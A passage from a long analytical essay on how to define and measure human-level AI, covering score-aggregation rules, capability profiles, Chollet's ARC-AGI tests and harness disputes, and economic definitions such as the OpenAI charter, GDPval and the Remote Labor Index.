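M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>,

where the s are the n domain scores and p controls how far a strength may offset a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the plain average. Lower values give more influence to the weakest scores. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages over that range, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve.

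| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

These are Fourati's own figures, and the average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues report. The geometric mean of 16% should be zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. It is positive only because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. With the ten scores above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives 15%, a billionth gives 8%, and a hundredth gives 39%, though GPT-5's abilities are the same in each case.

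The final figure of 24% is much less sensitive to the zero, since leaving the zero unchanged lowers it only to about 22%. But it depends heavily on the range of p. GPT-5 scores almost nothing when p is negative, so nearly half of Fourati's range adds very little to the average. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 45%, and averaging from −3 to 1 would give about 12%. Fourati argues that −1 to 1 is a moderate choice, strict enough to penalize gaps without reducing every uneven system to zero. That is sensible, but the result still depends on a choice of range that is a matter of judgment.

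Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI (10% to 18%, depending on the variant), and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests are not on a common scale, and a comparison with an easier benchmark would have favoured the plain average.

The stricter rules are good at showing where an improvement matters most. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. The plain average rises only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean rises from zero to 54%.

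Another answer is to avoid a total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that a system must clear a separate threshold for each family of abilities, with each family scored by the system's worst result in it. If each of Hendrycks and colleagues' narrower abilities counted as one result, GPT-5 would keep its full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, fall to 50% for general knowledge, and get zero in the other seven domains. Such a strict rule makes sense for certifying a system as safe for some purpose, but it would hide most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

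The choice of rule doesn't affect which systems score 100% overall, because every rule requires 100% in every domain for that. It does matter for measuring progress, and it matters if the standard is set below 100%. With Khoja's threshold of 95%, a system could score 100% in nine domains and 60% for storing memories, and pass with an average of 96%.

### Profiles in place of a score

Burnell and colleagues, who published their framework in March 2026, avoid the adding-up problem by reporting a profile. Their list also has ten items, which they call faculties, but the two lists differ. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several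 of the basic ones.

Mathematics and reading each have a domain in the other list but are only parts of these faculties, which could change a model's profile. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and DeepMind's list would spread those strengths over parts of perception, memory and problem solving. DeepMind's list also leaves out speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still record response times throughout. Removing speed from the other list would raise GPT-5's average from 57% to 60%.

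In this test, examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and be new to the system's developers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of educated adults then does the same tasks. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperformed on each faculty. If it beats 620 of 1,000 adults at reasoning, its reasoning is at the 62nd percentile.

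Percentiles measure every faculty in the same unit and compare the system directly with people, which Hendrycks and colleagues' marks do not. But they can exaggerate small differences on easy tasks. Suppose 95% of adults get all 20 questions right and the system gets 19. It has answered 95% of the questions correctly but is below the fifth percentile. That low rank is fair if the task is reading the dose on a medicine bottle and the system regularly gets one in 20 wrong. It is misleading if the mistake was a fluke, which is possible because language models can give very different answers when asked the same thing twice. Burnell and colleagues therefore want a margin of uncertainty around every result.

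Their paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate. Many are public, so models may have trained on the answers, and there are large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, inviting people to design tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. It accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and planned to announce the results on 1 June, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026). Besides new tests, a profile needs scores from a large sample of people on every one of them, which costs far more than running a model.

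### Bodies and earnings

The lists focus on mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure a mind's capabilities and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues add that physical abilities seemed to lag behind the rest, so requiring them would delay calling a system AGI even if it could already do nearly all mental work. They accept that a system might need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world, but treat this as a question about how to build AGI. Burnell and colleagues are less strict and list control of a body or robot as one kind of generation, but they leave touch and smell out of their detailed list because it is unclear how much these matter to intelligence.

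The basic argument is sound. Paralysis does not make a person less intelligent, so a definition of intelligence should not require working limbs. But the same argument applies to the senses. A blind lawyer would lose most of the ten points for visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and some of the points for working memory, yet nobody would deny that the lawyer has general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Hendrycks and colleagues also test reaction time and skill with a mouse, which look very much like tests of sensors and actuators.

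These definitions leave out economic value for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They want to measure the abilities that an educated person commonly has, whereas an economy depends on the specialised know-how of millions of people. Morris and colleagues object to waiting for market results, because a system might be able to do a job but be kept from doing it for legal, ethical or social reasons. They would count a system's ability to replace workers, whether or not it had replaced any.

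A system could score 100% on a cognitive test and still be of little use to an employer. Burnell and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the actual work.

### What a human test measures in a machine

The main objection to all these proposals is that the tests may lack construct validity when given to machines, meaning that they may not measure the abilities they are named after. Psychologists validated the tests by studying people. A person who repeats ten digits backwards has had to hold them in mind, so the task is a fair test of working memory. A language model can look at the digits again because they are still in its input, so it may get full marks without having anything like the ability the test was designed to detect.

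Tests can also understate how well a model reasons. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic reasoning test, asks people to complete visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on the original pictures, but score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same problems are described in words. An engineer likewise found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the puzzles were enlarged, which leaves their logic unchanged and would hardly affect a person. For these models, such tests largely measure visual processing. Some of the points GPT-5 lost under reasoning may therefore reflect a visual weakness for which it had already lost points under visual processing.

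The proposals anticipate much of this. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers and say researchers must check each one before using it. They prefer realistic tasks that people value, even when these are hard to mark. Burnell and colleagues name construct validity as a main source of uncertainty, and hope to reduce it with unseen questions and several differently built tasks for each faculty. These would at least show when a model does well on one reasoning task and badly on another with the same logic. Hendrycks and colleagues would reword questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. They also test narrow abilities separately to expose "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

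Hendrycks and colleagues' leading example is memory. A model that can read a very long text can appear to remember last week's work if somebody gives it the whole record every time. They say this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They make a similar complaint about models that search a database to avoid inventing facts.

These replies deal well with memorised answers but are less convincing about systems that reach the right answer by an unfamiliar route. Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both insist on judging a system by what it can do, not how it does it. By that principle, a model that keeps notes in a file and can use them correctly a month later does remember. If the notes fail after a month, a month-long test will reveal the failure without anyone having to call the method a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues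 have good practical reasons to distrust such workarounds, but if a workaround passed every test, however long, their only remaining objection would be a preference for human-like machinery.

Access to tools can change what a test measures. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a history test taken with a search engine measures the ability to search rather than memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

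The objection is therefore strongest against reading a score as evidence about *other* tasks. A system's score on visual puzzles directly shows whether it can solve visual puzzles. But researchers test ten abilities instead of ten thousand jobs because the abilities are supposed to predict performance in the jobs. Decades of data support that assumption for people, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to link each faculty to real-world performance in machines.

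The lists may also omit abilities that nearly all adults have to the same degree. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on differences between people's scores, so such abilities would not show up in the data. One candidate is the ability to keep pursuing a simple goal through weeks of interruptions. Todd lists organising a contractor to redo a bathroom among the things that AI still did worse than almost all humans, and guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

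François Chollet objects, in an argument Krakauer summarises, that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer with enough training data can train a system to be skilled at any particular task without giving it a general capacity to reason. This objection would apply even if the list were complete and the tests perfectly valid.

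## Learning new tasks as efficiently as people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task by training it or by writing their own knowledge into the program. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system gains *new* skills, and published a set of puzzles to test this, the first version of what is now called ARC-AGI. By November 2026 the best models had nearly solved three versions of the benchmark, but the foundation that runs it still did not claim that these models were AGI.

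### How to buy skill

Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a good move for each situation in a video game and, in a new situation, copies the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any game, but it would fail once the rules changed. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

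People judge one another's intelligence by skill, and with people this works. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability that would also help with other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers programmed in its skill at chess. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine does something clever. He argues that the critics of chess programs were right, since skill at chess is a sign of intelligence only in those who have to learn it.

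### The measure

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it did not know beforehand. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value.

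The three new terms are all defined in relation to the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of the information in that program that the system has before it starts to practise. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during practice that is still new to it. Information stays new until the system learns it, so if a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the information in the shortest program that the system could get neither from its priors nor from the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice.

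Chollet illustrates the last term, generalisation difficulty, with points on a line. During practice, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. If the simplest rule that fit the practice points also worked on every new point, the generalisation difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to anyone's score.

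Suppose two people learn the same card game equally well. In this invented example, both start with 0.2 of what they need to know, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first gains another 0.3 from a few evenings of play and scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see everything four times, so the experience term is 1.2 and the score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.2), or about 0.36. A program whose designers had written in nine tenths of the solution would score lower than either, however well it played. Its priors would be 0.9, leaving at most 0.1 for generalisation difficulty, so its score could not exceed about 0.11.

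Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, they depend on finding the shortest programs. Somebody must also choose the range of tasks, which Chollet thinks is unavoidable. He accepts the no-free-lunch theorem and rejects the idea of an absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim, climb and play basketball, but they are useless on Venus. He would therefore compare machines with people only on tasks that both can learn, from similar starting knowledge, and at the same final skill level. The last condition prevents a system from scoring higher than people by quickly reaching only mediocre skill.

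### Two sets of still puzzles

The first ARC-AGI test had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each shows about three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid for which the solver must draw the exact "after". In one puzzle, a diagonal line travels across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. The solver isn't told this rule and must work it out from the examples. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. They assume only a grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some psychologists believe people are born with.

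The test remained difficult for AI systems for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. The first big change came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up this non-profit in 2024 to run the tests.

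ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. A forum post from that spring, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports that o3 scored 3% and ordinary people averaged 60%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Part of that rise may itself come from extensive practice on similar puzzles rather than more efficient learning. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These match the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to the digits, but the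 model had been given only the digits, with no mention of the test. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, though not that it knew the answers. Such familiarity is still the kind of advantage that the test was meant to exclude.

### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

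The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Level scores can rise to 115%, so a very good level can make up for a slightly poor one, but no game counts for more than 100%. Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matched the baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%.

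To set the baseline, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could distort that standard.

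ARC Prize (2026) launched the games with the slogan that humans score 100%, which means that at least two people finished each game. Most people did not finish most of the games. In the published records for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, 12 of 14 players failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Each level's baseline excludes people who failed it, so an AI that scores 100% has matched typical *successful* players, a higher standard than matching typical people.

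Even so, the leading models were far below human level at first. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both newer models scored lower. The scores then rose within months.

| Date | Model family | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
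| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The 70.3% figure also comes from ARC Prize, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026.

### Whether a better memory is help

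The last two columns differ because of the harness. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol was given a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

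The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet answered by distinguishing two kinds of harness. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use if testers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both its standard harness and an adapted one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

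Some observers think the gap discredits the higher number. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also notes that many reports, including one of The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

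A harness can certainly supply reasoning that a model would otherwise have to do itself. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, and the model still scored zero on another game. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was the researchers' own. But the adapted harness contains nothing about any game, and Astra scored 99.9% on secret games.

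Preserving a player's thoughts from one move to the next looks more like removing a handicap. People would also play badly if they lost every thought after each move and had to continue from their own notes, and the human testers did not have to do that. So the adapted result is the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairer comparison between models, since all of them get the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, which may be true, though the human testers did not face them. The choice of harness also affects which company is ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, but it trails on ARC Prize's leaderboard, with 97.7% against GPT-6.2's adapted result of 100%.

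In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, a combat calculator and a model of the patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats performance in this setup as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

### What the action count leaves out

Astra did well by the test's own standard. In the adapted harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

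The scoring rule, however, counts only the actions a player takes in the game, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) emphasises, so a model can think for any length of time before each move without losing points. If the score were based on money, people would still be far ahead. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

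A bigger omission is that the action count measures only experience, while Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text and practice problems before it played the games, and nobody knows how much of what it needed it had already learned. The foundation responds by keeping the games unlike one another and unlike existing video games. This is sensible and makes memorised solutions very unlikely, but it cannot show that the model and a person from San Francisco started with the same knowledge, which Chollet's own rules for a fair comparison require.

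It is also somewhat unclear which weakness the early failures exposed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the games, since a model receives the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could win through the same interface once it had the right strategy. One success in one game is weak evidence, and a harness that runs code on the grid may also make the grid easier to read.

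### A new test for each one beaten

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it has almost no points left to gain. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and that it had warned when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most real-world situations, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Knoop said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

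The foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that the foundation had begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. By that account, the field can declare AGI when ARC Prize has no gaps left to test.

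The foundation can mostly be defended against the charge that it moves the goal whenever somebody reaches it. Replacing a flawed test does not change the ability being measured, and the foundation's definition of that ability has hardly changed since 2019. That year, Chollet called the first test a work in progress and listed its faults. He wrote that nobody had established whether success at the puzzles predicted success at anything else. He also wanted a version in which the solver could try things out and get feedback, with a score based on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that description, which he wrote before any machine had made much progress on the puzzles.

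But this method is a poor way to decide when AGI has arrived, for two reasons. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so machines start with a low score on every new version. A score of under 1% therefore showed that a gap existed, but not how wide it was or how much it mattered, and six months later the gap had closed. Whether any gaps remain also depends on how hard somebody looks for them. Ingenious designers might keep finding odd tasks that people do better long after people stopped caring about the difference.

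The proposed next subjects would be a bigger change than any so far. The comparison group for the games was members of the public, and fewer than half of their attempts succeeded. Hardly any of those people could improve an AI system or make an original discovery. If a machine has to do that to count as AGI, the standard has moved from ordinary people to exceptional ones. The phrase "any skill a human can" acquire covers this, since some humans learn to make discoveries, but researchers would have to decide again which humans "as efficiently as a human can" refers to.

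### Learning that lasts

None of the three versions requires a system to remember what it learned on earlier tasks, a limit that is more relevant to ordinary work. Chollet's formula assumes that a system starts each task from the same initial state. He mentions that animals learn continuously across overlapping tasks, but leaves this as an extension. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must learn from one level to the next, but it does not have to remember anything for the next game.

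Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring and building on knowledge and skills over months or years, as an employee does between the first week on the job and a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect make it a requirement for AGI by testing whether a system can store new memories.

Engineers are trying to supply this ability from outside the model. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions while it plays a game, without changing the model itself. As with memory, the test should be whether the approach works. An examiner could give a system 20 related jobs over two months and see whether the later ones took less practice. If the first job took 400 attempts and the last took 50, the system learned. Chollet suggested a similar test in 2019, measuring how much practice an AI trained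 on one video game needs to master new games of the same kind.

His formula fits such a test badly because what a system learned from the first 19 jobs becomes part of its priors for the twentieth, and priors lower the score. Someone who learns Italian in a few months because they already speak Spanish would get little credit for it. That is reasonable if the aim is to isolate learning ability, but an experienced adult's capability comes mostly from this kind of knowledge.

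### Whether efficiency is the right thing to measure

The last point leads to a wider objection, that human-level AI is about how much a system can do, which is different from how efficiently it learns. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

A surgical robot might need ten million simulated operations to learn what a trainee learns in a few hundred real ones. If it then operates as well as the trainee, the patient has no reason to care how much practice it needed. Its makers also have to train it only once, because they can copy the result to every hospital, while each new trainee has to start from the beginning. Conversely, a gifted child may learn faster than a surgeon, but that doesn't qualify the child to operate.

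Chollet concedes much of this. He calls skill a perfectly good measure when people only want the specified task done, and he presents his definition as a guide for research, not as the only valid one. His reply concerns tasks that nobody can specify in advance. When the hospital buys a new instrument, or a patient turns out to have unusual anatomy, there may be no simulator and no time to build one. Practice is scarce or dangerous, and a system that needs ten million attempts to learn can't do the job.

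Learning efficiency therefore limits ability mainly where practice is hard to get. A system trained on every existing occupation could match people across the whole economy at release, even if it learned very slowly. How soon it fell behind as the work changed would depend on how quickly and cheaply someone could retrain it.

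## Replacing human labour: economic definitions

Under definitions based on work, a system that could do every existing job would count as human-level AI, however slowly it had learned. These definitions are attractive because employers already have ways of judging whether someone does a job properly. But wages and prices change, partly because of AI, so what counts as human-level also changes under any definition that depends on them.

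### Three tests based on work

In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of 22 jobs from an American employment listing, including paralegal, financial examiner, marriage counsellor, roofer's helper and dishwasher. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them. He would reply, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs.

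No single human does all the jobs that humans do, so the employment test demands far more breadth than any person has. It demands only modest skill, though, since "acceptably" means little more than well enough to keep the job.

Jobs are also hard to count. If each job title counts once, geographers matter as much as shop assistants, although there are far more shop assistants. Another problem is that a machine can reduce the work in a job without doing it the way a person did. The dishwashing machines that restaurants have used for decades clean the plates but do not clear the tables, scrape off the food or mop the floor, so it is not obvious what fraction of a human dishwasher's job they do.

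OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is a lower threshold than "all jobs". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018.

In Mustafa Suleyman's test, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He wanted to replace the Turing test, which he thought gave no information about what a system could do or whether it could plan far ahead (Fortune, 2023). Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes some of the steps, such as researching an opportunity in online retail, producing blueprints for a product and finding a manufacturer. Passing would show "artificial capable intelligence", Suleyman's name for programs that achieve complex goals with minimal human intervention. He considers this a more useful short-term target than AGI. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn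 it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when he restated the test in January 2026, he specified that the AI must make the money legally.

A bank balance is an unusually clear score, but a single success would prove little. A program that staked the whole $100,000 on one fair bet at nine to one would have its million one time in ten. Examiners would therefore need many runs. They would also have to accept that most people would fail, so the threshold is well above the typical adult's level. And the test gets harder as more systems take it, because a thousand copies of a program cannot all profit from the same gap in the market. (The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly discussed has the same problems on a larger scale.)

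Suleyman's test does capture work that has no natural end. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running an online business, argues for testing such work. Most tests of work stop when the agent hands something in, so they cannot show whether the agent would recover from an unexpected failure or use its own history to improve.

### The charter's words in turn

**Highly autonomous.** The most sensible reading is that the system should need no more supervision than a competent person in the same job. "Highly" has no exact threshold, and employees are not fully autonomous either, since they have managers and ask questions. A system that does good work only while somebody directs and corrects it does not qualify. For example, language models drafted most of the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), but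 human researchers directed them, checked the facts and revised the text, so the models did a large part of a policy analyst's job with little autonomy.

The charter's word "outperform" sets a stricter standard than matching people, and it leaves out cost. A system that drafted slightly worse contracts than a lawyer for a hundredth of the price would take a lot of work from lawyers without outperforming them. A system that drafted better contracts at ten times the price would take almost none of their work, even though it outperformed them. The charter therefore does not quite define economic substitution, the replacement of human labour by AI at equal or better quality and cost, although people often read it that way. It also does not specify whether a system with good average performance still qualifies if it occasionally fails badly. An employer would soon dismiss an analyst who made up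 the figures in one report out of ten, even if the other nine were the best in the office.

In the charter, **most** could mean more than half of occupations, workers or wages. A hypothetical town has 100 workers: 30 analysts who earn $100,000 a year each, 50 carers and cleaners who earn $24,000, and 20 builders who earn $40,000. An AI system that outperforms the analysts but can do nothing else covers one of the three occupational groups and 30% of the workers, but 60% of the wages ($3 million out of $5 million), so it is AGI only if the charter means wages.

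The phrase "economically valuable" points to wages or prices, and Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to that. She told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that the phrase contains a value judgement. In her view, what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and "what societies choose to reward", and the definition favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. A home health aide, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, does economically valuable work, but the same care might not count when a daughter gives it to her father unpaid.

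Johnson is right that pay is a poor guide to worth, and it is also a poor guide to difficulty. Cleaning hotel rooms pays badly because many people can do it, but that does not make it easy for a robot. A machine could therefore do the work that accounts for most of the wage bill while lacking skills that nearly everyone has. This is a serious defect if "economically valuable" is supposed to define intelligence. It matters less for predicting when AI could disrupt the economy, because what employers now spend on each kind of work is a reasonable first estimate of what is at stake.

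### When the work gets cheap

The wage bill changes, though. Suppose AI takes over all the analysis in the imaginary town at a tenth of what the analysts charged. If the town buys as much analysis as before, it now spends $300,000 on it and still spends $2 million on care, cleaning and building. Analysis has fallen from 60% of the value of the town's work to 13%, so a system that did "most economically valuable work" last year does only a small part of it this year, even though it has lost no ability. If the town spends all its savings on more care and building, the figure drops to 6%.

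Cheaper analysis might lead the town to buy more of it. But at the new price it would have to buy almost seven times as much to keep analysis above half of the total.

Something like this has already happened in farming. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* points out that the vast majority of people in pre-industrial societies were subsistence farmers, and that tractors, fertilisers and other inventions have since eliminated about 90% of the jobs that existed then. A machine that could do all the farm work would have covered most of the valuable work in such a society, but it would cover very little in a rich country today.

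One remedy is to fix the weights at a particular date, for example by using wages from 2018, the year of the charter. Statisticians do the same when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The system in the town then stays at 60% even if prices change. But the basket goes out of date, and a list of jobs from 2018 does not include people who supervise AI agents.

Updating the weights every year has a worse drawback. AI could take over one occupation after another and never account for half of the current total, because work that machines do cheaply shrinks as a share of spending while work that only people can do keeps its price. This strengthens the complaint by Goldfeder and colleagues that anyone testing the charter's definition would face an ever-growing set of tasks. Anyone using the definition should therefore specify which year's weights apply.

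### Tests on set tasks

In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that the exams that qualify people for jobs can mislead when the candidate is a machine. These exams would be easy to use, but they share this weakness with psychological tests, so several groups have built tests out of actual work instead.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, 220 of which are public, based on their own work. The tasks include making a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a series of social media posts from a set of reference files (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*). Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and decide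 which is better.

When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47% of the comparisons and GPT-5 in 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. In a later update, the top model reached about 74%. By this measure, models passed parity with experienced professionals some time ago. The company Artificial Analysis now uses the tasks to rank models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place, but the ranking does not show how far any model is ahead of a professional.

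### Tests on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 of the projects. Each has the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the product the freelancer made. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its stone changed to a different cut. In another, the only input is a recorded voice-over, and the client wants a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company.

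Three people judge whether each result meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version, and so whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The majority decides, and the score is the percentage of projects that pass.

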